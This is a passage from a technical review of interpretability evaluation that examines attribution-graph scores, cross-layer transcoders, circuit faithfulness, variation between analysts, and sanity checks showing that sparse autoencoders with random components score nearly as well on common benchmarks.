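For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the graph from their largest CLT for 18L. The graph from per-layer transcoders, whose latents contribute only to their own layer, has nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs also brought the biggest average improvement across unpruned graphs for many prompts.

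The difference comes mainly from path length. For another prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from a token to the output has 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Combining the figures for the two prompts gives a rough illustration. If 80% of the influence is explained at each step with the CLT, then 0.80^2.3, or about 60%, is explained over the whole path. With per-layer transcoders, 78% per step gives 0.78^3.7, or about 40%. Both results are close to the replacement scores for the first prompt, though its paths may differ in length and real steps are not all explained equally well.

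The definitions also imply an exact relation for any single graph. As one traces influence back from the output, completeness gives the average share that avoids error nodes at each step, so

1 − replacement = (1 − completeness) × average number of steps

This average includes paths that stop early at an error node. In the small example above, 30% of the influence takes one step and 70% takes two, so the average is 1.7 steps, and 0.20 × 1.7 = 0.34. The two scores for the first 18L prompt imply an average of about 2.0 steps with the CLT and 2.9 with per-layer transcoders. If the CLT's graph also averaged 2.9 steps, its replacement score would be about 0.43, so roughly three quarters of the CLT's advantage on that prompt comes from shorter paths.

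So it matters whether the original model also uses the shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapses into latents at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and may remove only repetition. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents also reinforce each other over several layers, and the CLT's graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also has this reinforcement, the CLT misrepresents the model.

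*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small model that computes logical functions by a known method. The CLT rewrote a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, which gave the right outputs but misrepresented how the model computed them. A forum version of the paper attributes this to common sparsity penalties, which can reward such shortcuts. It also reports preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models. The replacement score can't reveal this error because shortcuts raise the score.

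### From hundreds of nodes to a few dozen

Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. They call these thresholds arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

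To score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The loss of completeness per node removed rises quickly as the graph shrinks. Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by 0.04, while removing 28 nodes, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12. Completeness falls by 0.17 between the lightest pruning in the table and the default.

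Completeness is also a less strict measure than the replacement score. If influence in the default graph takes two steps on average, a completeness of 0.70 means a replacement score of about 0.40. Most of the influence on the output would then pass through at least one error node or removed node.

### Diagrams without a score

Fifty-five nodes are still too many for a simple explanation, so researchers group similar latents by hand into "supernodes" and draw only the most interesting ones. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses such diagrams to explain the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One diagram explains how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It shows Dallas leading to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together leading to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly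 distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

Ameisen and colleagues write that they intentionally don't measure the sufficiency of these diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary parts. In an addition problem, for example, many latents represent only that the prompt is about maths, and others make the model more likely to output a number. Without them the model would not give a sensible answer, but they don't explain why it answers 95 instead of 96.

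This is a good reason not to judge a diagram by its score alone. A diagram could perfectly explain the choice between 95 and 96 and still have a low completeness. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) supports this with an experiment on how Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Latents for the planned word carried only a small share of the total influence. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passes through latents that promote an article but don't distinguish "a" from "an". Yet when the right article was "an", switching the planning latents off made the models less likely to choose it. Multiplying those latents' activation by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the models had failed.

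But it isn't a good reason to leave out the score. Besides the boring latents, a diagram omits error nodes, whose content nobody knows, and latents that the researchers couldn't interpret or didn't notice. Without figures, readers can't tell how much of the omitted influence belongs to each group. The researchers could publish the score with this breakdown. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing similar prompts and leaving out whatever is active in all of them, which would make the choice of "boring" latents depend less on judgement.

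*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) scores one hand-made diagram of the same Dallas question for Gemma 2 2B. The diagram keeps 21 of the original graph's 1,182 latents and groups them into five supernodes. Its completeness is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30, so 70% of the influence on the output passes through something outside the diagram. An automated grouping of 458 latents into eight supernodes has a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

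Birardi and Paulo then tested whether these latents control the answer. They started from prompts about cities in the 49 other states, suppressed the latents for the original state and amplified those for Texas, Dallas and Austin. With the hand-picked Texas latents from the small diagram, the model's answer changed to Austin for 38 of the 49 states. With the automated grouping, which had some twenty times as many latents, it changed for 40. Using about 100 latents chosen only for their high influence changed it for 6, and using random latents changed it for none.

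The default setting amplified the latents twentyfold, so the test doesn't measure their effect at normal strength. Birardi and Paulo also tried several combinations of supernodes for each state and counted a success if any worked. But the high-influence latents mostly failed under similarly favorable conditions, so a latent's influence score is a poor guide to whether it determines this particular answer.

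### Why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs also freeze attention patterns, so they show what information the heads move between tokens but not why the heads attend to one token instead of another. Neither score measures this omission. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, so it explains only that the model copied the name. This unhelpful graph could still score very well, because a direct edge from a token counts as fully explained.

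The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of the token "B" in the list of options, but not how the model picked the option with 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. Before the final normalisation, a head's attention from one token to another is a product of two vectors, one from each token. If each vector is a sum of latents plus a residual, the product is a sum over pairs of latents, and one can list the largest pairs. For the multiple-choice question, the list includes latents for "correct answer" on the tokens of the right option. Suppressing these latents on the right option and adding them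 to a wrong one changes the model's answer.

To attribute each edge to particular heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, but as a result attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear. They had tried two designs that kept the transcoders, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

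A graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may respond differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later latents in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

That is a fairly strong correlation, but the test is partly circular. With attention frozen, the weights used to draw an edge almost determine the direct effect of one latent on the next, so only effects further along a chain are a real test of the graph. The comparison also leaves out the sign of each effect.

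A more demanding test made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared their responses at each later layer. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared length of the replacement model's error was about 40% of the squared length of the original model's response. The responses differed considerably more at further layers, especially in strength. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did no better on this test and often did slightly worse.

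Experiments on individual diagrams are a less demanding test. In the Dallas example, replacing the Texas latents with California ones makes the model answer "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step. But the researchers usually change whole groups of latents at once, often by more than their natural strength, and choose the layers where the effect is largest. This confirms that a step in the diagram exists but doesn't show how much of the answer depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

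The published examples are also chosen from the successful attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even the successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A completeness of 0.80 for one graph therefore doesn't mean that researchers can explain 80% of what the model does.

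### Better dictionaries and edited facts

Since 2025, other groups have trained CLTs on open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training them, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its CLTs explain only 70 to 80% of the variance, so a graph can score well on these influence measures even when the CLT misses much of each MLP's output.

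Zhuo and colleagues tried to improve the scores by changing how the CLT chooses its latents. Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others, so a fixed number of latents per layer wastes some of them. Their Cross-Layer TopK design pools the candidates from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base and keeps the best 360 for each token. The middle layers get up to 14 latents each, and the last layer gets fewer than one on average. On 100 prompts, it beat three other designs on both scores:

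| Design | Latents per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| TopK across layers and a whole batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The improvements are small, and the design with the most unexplained variance has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to the design's extra latents, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. The variance figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them first tokens, so that a few huge values don't inflate the figures.

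Scores from different experiments are hard to compare. The new CLT's average replacement score of 0.617 is close to the 0.61 of the 18L example graph, but its completeness score is 0.90 rather than 0.80. The relation between the two scores implies that influence takes about four steps in the Qwen graphs and two in the 18L example. Prompt length also complicates comparison, since *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose as conversations got longer, and left the explanation to future work.

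A high average score can also hide a failure on the fact someone wants to study. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used MEMIT to change a single fact in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They built graphs for the edited model with the CLT trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. Training the CLT further on the edited model's activations over general text didn't restore the replacement score.

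MEMIT changes the weights of several MLPs, and the edit appears in the error nodes. At the first edited MLP, the CLT receives the same input as before and makes the same prediction, so the whole change in the MLP's output counts as error. Later latents can respond to this change, but they can't be used to trace its source.

Friedman and Song interpret the gap between the two scores as a sign that error nodes are absorbing what the CLT can no longer model. This is probably right, but much of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. If influence takes four steps on average, a loss of 0.06 in completeness lowers the replacement score by 0.24. Anyone who looked only at completeness would hardly notice that the graph had lost the fact.

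### Two rankings of the same connections

Edges in an attribution graph apply to one prompt. One can use the weights alone to find connections that hold across prompts. The virtual weight V_ij from latent i to a later latent j is the inner product of j's encoder direction with the sum of i's decoder directions for the layers in between. It gives the strength of the direct route through the residual stream and excludes routes through attention.

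Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a latent in 18L that makes the model say the name of a game, and many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games. The cause is interference, which overlapping directions also produce within a single activation. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that never fire on the same text. In a sample of 1,000 latents, many of the largest positive weights joined latents that were never active together over about 150 million tokens.

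They therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the source fires when the target is active, and call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA_ij = V_ij × (average of a_i × a_j) / (average of a_j)

The game latent's leading connections make much more sense when ranked this way, although the weights are the same. Another "say a game name" latent and one for ultimate frisbee are near the top of both lists, but many of the unrelated latents disappear from this one.

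Ranking latents by TWERA can reverse their order by virtual weight. Suppose three latents have virtual weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.05 to the game latent, and their average activations, weighted by how strongly the game latent fires, are 0, 0.2 and 10. Their TWERA values are then 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the latent with the largest weight has no influence in practice.

However, Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which latents fire together, not just on the weights. Latents about games tend to fire on the same texts, whether or not one helps to activate another. The texts alone would therefore partly explain a sensible-looking list.

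TWERA also misses inhibition. If one latent always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero however large the negative weight. Attribution graphs have a similar gap because by default they show only active latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "can't answer" latents are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan wouldn't show these latents, although their suppression helps explain why the model answers. Comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed them.

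## Agreement circuits scored at one size and interpreted at another

The scores for attribution graphs add up calculated influences. One can also test a circuit, the small part of a model that supposedly produces some behaviour, by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They report that fewer than 100 nodes account for most of the behaviour. But the circuit they go on to explain retains only 21% of it. (The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.)

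### Choosing nodes by their effect

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings, on the output of every attention and MLP layer, and on the residual stream after every layer. The SAEs left 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained. Each latent and each SAE's error became a possible node in the circuit. The same latent at two positions in the sentence counts as two nodes.

They used four kinds of sentence:

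| Structure | Example | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do, does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

Every sentence has a partner in which the subject's number is different, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric m is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads the original sentence but the node takes its value from the partner:

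IE(a) = m(original, with a set to a_partner) − m(original)

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every node. Marks and colleagues instead approximate it with integrated gradients, multiplying the change in the node's value by the average slope of m at ten points between the two values. They average each node's effect over all examples and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value, so a circuit can include nodes that favour the wrong verb.

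With a threshold of 0.1, a node must change the odds between the two verbs by about 10% to be included in the circuit. This would exclude a hundred nodes with an effect of 0.05 each, although their combined effect could be larger than that of any single node in the circuit.

### What faithfulness measures

To score a circuit C, Marks and colleagues fix every node outside it at its average value for that position in the sentence. This is mean ablation. With M as the full model and ∅ as the empty circuit, in which every node is at its average:

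faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness differs from accuracy. Suppose the full model gives the right verb a log-probability 4 higher than the wrong one, and the empty circuit gives both the same log-probability. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 then reduces the difference to 0.84, which makes the right verb 2.3 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 55 times in the full model. Such a circuit could choose the right verb most of the time and still lack most of what makes the full model confident.

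The paper also reports "completeness", which is the faithfulness of everything except the circuit, so its ideal value is zero. This is a different measure from the completeness score of an attribution graph.

Both tests start at layer 2. Early components mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit, so there is little reason to expect the early part of a circuit to carry over to the test sentences.

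### Fewer than 100 nodes, and 86

The figure of fewer than 100 nodes is an average over the four structures, based on circuits found at a series of thresholds. About 1,500 neurons were needed to explain even half of the behaviour. The figure of 0.21 comes from one circuit, for agreement across a relative clause, found at a threshold of 0.1. Marks and colleagues chose that threshold so that they would have a manageable number of nodes to annotate.

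That circuit has 86 nodes, so it is hardly smaller than the circuits that supposedly explain most of the behaviour. The average probably includes easier structures, since simple agreement doesn't require the model to carry the subject's number past another noun. The 86 nodes also include some in the embeddings, which can't raise a score that starts at layer 2. Whatever the reason, the headline figure doesn't describe the circuit in the diagram. The paper's appendix also shows circuits for the other three structures, two of them with a stricter threshold of 0.2, but doesn't report their faithfulness.

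The explanation itself is plausible. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, and help move the subject's number to the end of that phrase, where the model predicts the verb. The circuits for these two structures share more than 85% of their latents.

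### Removing the error nodes

A circuit's hundred nodes can include error nodes as well as latents. A latent contributes one number times a fixed direction, while an error node contains a vector of 512 numbers. A circuit that includes the error node at some point in the residual stream gets everything the SAE missed there.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach, however many latents it included.

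Lieberum and colleagues likewise found that SAEs degrade the model more when inserted into the residual stream than at the output of a single sublayer. In Pythia-70M, inserting one SAE into the residual stream raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP and at most 0.05 for an attention layer.

The named latents explain agreement only together with an unnamed remainder that the model can't do without. In the reverse test, removing just a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error node left in place. The latents are therefore necessary but not sufficient. Necessity is easier to show than sufficiency, because a last-layer latent that promotes plural verbs would pass this test regardless of how the model had worked out that the subject was plural.

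### Editing a classifier

A small circuit can still show which parts decide an outcome, and the paper's best evidence for this is an editing experiment. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone, which is largely what it did.

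They found a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier, read what each one responds to, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. They then removed the 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
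| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the labels were right. It also shows that the omitted parts mattered little for this purpose, because if much of the classifier's information about gender had bypassed the 55 latents, its accuracy for gender would have stayed well above 50%.

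But the edit left the rest of the model running, including all the error nodes, so it doesn't show that the latents would be enough on their own. Gender is also an easy case, since biographies are full of pronouns and names. Agreement across a clause requires several steps, and some of them may depend on the remainder.

### The neurons catch up

The contrast with 1,500 neurons has not held up well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. Marks and colleagues had counted any single entry of an activation vector as a neuron, including entries of an MLP's output, whereas Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden units. Each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to take on a specific role. Circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits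 of output entries.

The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with a better way of estimating effects. Circuits of about 200 neurons were then nearly perfectly faithful. These circuits need no error nodes because neurons are part of the original model.

This removes one argument for SAE circuits, but the scored circuit is still larger than the explained one. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects, then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity altered the model's top answer. Like the editing experiment, this supports the labels but doesn't show how much the other 234 neurons contribute. They write that a reasonably comprehensive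 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How faithfulness grows with size

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured the price of a readable circuit on a different task. Given "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", the model should continue with "Arthur". This task is called indirect object identification. They ranked the latents of cross-layer transcoders and kept a fixed number for each prompt:

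| Latents kept | Faithfulness, Llama 3.2 1B | Faithfulness, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

(The baseline here is a corrupted prompt rather than average activations, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those for agreement.)

In Llama, each of the first 50 latents adds about ten times as much faithfulness, on average, as each of the next 750, but the 750 add more in total (0.46 compared with 0.30). The main text covers circuits of up to 200 latents because people struggle to understand larger ones, and an appendix covers the larger sizes. Money is less of an obstacle, since labelling and checking all 800 latents would cost about $19 at the paper's estimate of about two cents each.

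Scores on individual prompts also differ widely from the averages. For Gemma, the standard deviation is between 0.40 and 0.52 at every size, so a circuit of 50 latents probably does nothing useful on some prompts.

The circuit of 50 latents leaves out part of the explanation that the circuit of 100 contains. For example, only the larger circuit includes a latent that fires on the "and" joining "Arthur" and "Ruby", so the smaller one lacks the step that marks the two names as a pair.

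Ranking latents one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. When Chen and colleagues replaced single latents, most replacements had no effect because other latents compensated. In Llama, only about 255 of some 4,200 active latents had a measurable effect. Their method therefore gives extra weight to latents near the cutoff that work well with those already chosen. At 50 latents, this raised the Llama circuit's faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.30, twice the 0.15 that a rival ranking reached with the same number of latents.

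### Different analysts, different circuits

If the method affects a circuit's score, it may also affect the circuit's interpretation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLPs. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they redrew the examples at random from the same dataset, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

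The agreement circuit changed less than the circuits for the other tasks when they varied the method. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, they compared the circuits from seven settings with the most typical circuit. Changing how the effects were averaged or how components were ablated left an overlap of 0.81 to 0.96. Changing how the effects were estimated lowered it to between 0.53 and 0.58. At that overlap, two circuits of 22 connections each share about 15. For a task about comparing years, the overlap fell as low as 0.09.

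All seven agreement circuits gave a different output from the full model on 73 to 76% of inputs. The circuits mostly had the same important connections, but none was a good substitute for the model.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in the circuit analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale wrote a short description of each circuit, giving its size and dominant layers, and 73% of pairs of circuits had different descriptions. Early layers dominated in the most common description and late layers in the second most common.

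The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, but this figure overstates the disagreement because about four in five pairs differ in size. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lies entirely within one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1%.

Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the methods find something real. But the 27% includes the largest circuits, which all had the same statement, as random circuits of that size did. Among circuits with 10 connections, which are the easiest to read, the statements differed in 45% of pairs.

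Mahale found that, at every size, different circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would predict. They should have matched consistently if they were equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism.

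## How readable stories arise from leading terms alone

If different methods lead to different descriptions of the same behaviour, a description can make sense without being right. Researchers usually start with whatever is strongest, such as the largest terms in a sum or the texts on which a latent fires most, and look for what these have in common. People and language models nearly always find a common theme, so judging a description requires knowing how often the same procedure would produce an equally good one for something meaningless.

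### Patterns in random directions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured how often people find a pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and picked out the ten that most activated each neuron or random direction they tested. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found one in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions, and 14% of the 29 random sets. The samples are small, but a random direction gave a readable pattern about as often as a neuron did.

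The patterns also changed with the text collection. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they were about dated historical events, and in novels they were about characters taking out documents or other objects. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT places similar sentences close together and sentences from each dataset in their own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be near each other and have something in common, whether or not the direction means anything.

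### How little of a neuron's effect the top examples cover

Even when a neuron does respond to what its top examples show, these may account for little of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time. For each of 50,000 images, they measured how much this changed the model's accuracy and loss:

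| Images, ranked by the neuron's activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top half | 77.5% |

One common method bases its descriptions on the top 15 images, and another uses the top 100. Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but together they contribute little because there are so few of them.

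These shares add up absolute changes, so many tiny changes in opposite directions accumulate instead of cancelling, which may make the weaker activations look more important than they are. The pattern may also differ between networks and kinds of effect, since the effects that Gandelsman and colleagues studied in CLIP were significant for fewer than 2% of images.

A neuron's weaker activations can have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A description based on the top images would leave out the animals.

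Descriptions can also be a poor guide to a neuron's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used descriptions by GPT-4 to choose which neurons to change in a language model. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. For numerical expressions, choosing by description worked better than chance, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activity correlated best with the relevant tokens.

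### High variance explained, few features found

SAEs are supposed to give more meaningful units than neurons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores show that they do. In their first test, on synthetic data, an SAE explained 67% of the variance but matched only three of 3,200 known directions, even though it had the right number of latents and the right number of active terms (about 20).

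The gap is less surprising given how many elements the dictionary has for a 100-dimensional space. Under Fletcher and colleagues' limit, 20 terms from a dictionary of this size could explain up to 97% of pure noise, so reaching 67% is possible with many wrong dictionaries.

One of the four designs, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on how many terms can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. When they made some features much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs 7 to 9%, almost all for the most common features. The explained variance was about 71%.

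### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. They built three of these:

- **Frozen decoder:** The latents' directions stay random, while the encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** The weights that determine when a latent fires stay random, while its threshold and its direction are learnable.
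- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They chose the third because SAEs seem to learn most of what they need for reconstruction without their directions changing much. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

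If the usual scores measure learned features, ordinary SAEs should clearly win. The abstract instead reports 0.87 for the frozen versions and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. But each comparison uses the frozen version that did best on that measure. For one SAE design at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the full results were:

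| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No frozen version comes close on every measure. The frozen decoder nearly ties on probing with one latent but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

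For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents from up to 15 of its top texts. A second copy used the description to decide which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Half of those texts do, so guessing scores 0.5. The inactive texts were random, so a vague description could be enough to score well. A vague description could also be enough in the matching test, which GPT-4o-mini passed 73% of the time for meta-latents.

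The high score came from the soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, but in a dictionary of 73,728 latents that would still be about 22,000 readable ones, more than enough to fill a table of examples. Labels from the frozen versions include "terms related to measurements and quantities" and words for kindness.

Sparse probing also lets the researcher choose among many latents. For a concept such as positive sentiment, the researcher picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then classifies new examples with that latent alone. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, almost any concept will correlate with a few of them.

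Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It aims to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well an edit changes one attribute and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, so we can learn little from the near-ties there. Shi and colleagues also consider the middle layer of Gemma the informative comparison.

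### How random the frozen versions are

When one part of the model is frozen, the other parts can still learn. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns which texts activate each latent, and the interpretability score is based on those texts. A good score is therefore evidence that the decoder directions don't need to be learned, but not that training is unnecessary.

For the frozen decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions to match the covariance of real activations, so they weren't fully random. With uniformly random directions, the variance explained falls to 43%.

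The soft-frozen decoder is even further from random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction, the latent can end up at

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. In 2,304 dimensions, a given feature is nearly perpendicular to almost every random direction, so training could give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it. By chance, the best match among all 73,728 starting directions would be only about 0.1.

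Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of being able to align exactly with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough to score well. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. The soft-frozen results are therefore stronger evidence that good scores don't require accurate directions than that they don't require learned directions.

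The abstract's word "match" is also too strong. Across all layers, models and frozen versions, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing, with only three training runs each. But the gaps are often small. A score that falls so little when half the dictionary can't learn is weak evidence for any particular label. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

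### Tests that separate learned from random

Harder tests do show a difference between SAEs with learned decoders and SAEs with random ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) changed two, four or six latents in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task with two names, and checked whether the model responded as if the names or their order had been different. With SAEs trained on the task's sentences, these edits could change the order and, to a small extent, the name. They worked much worse with SAEs that had a frozen random decoder.

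However, SAEs trained on ordinary web text, as most published SAEs are, did about as badly as the frozen ones. An edit often required changing 32 or more latents. With a dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built from labelled examples, an edit required swapping only one feature, and the result agreed with the true edit more than 80% of the time. Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

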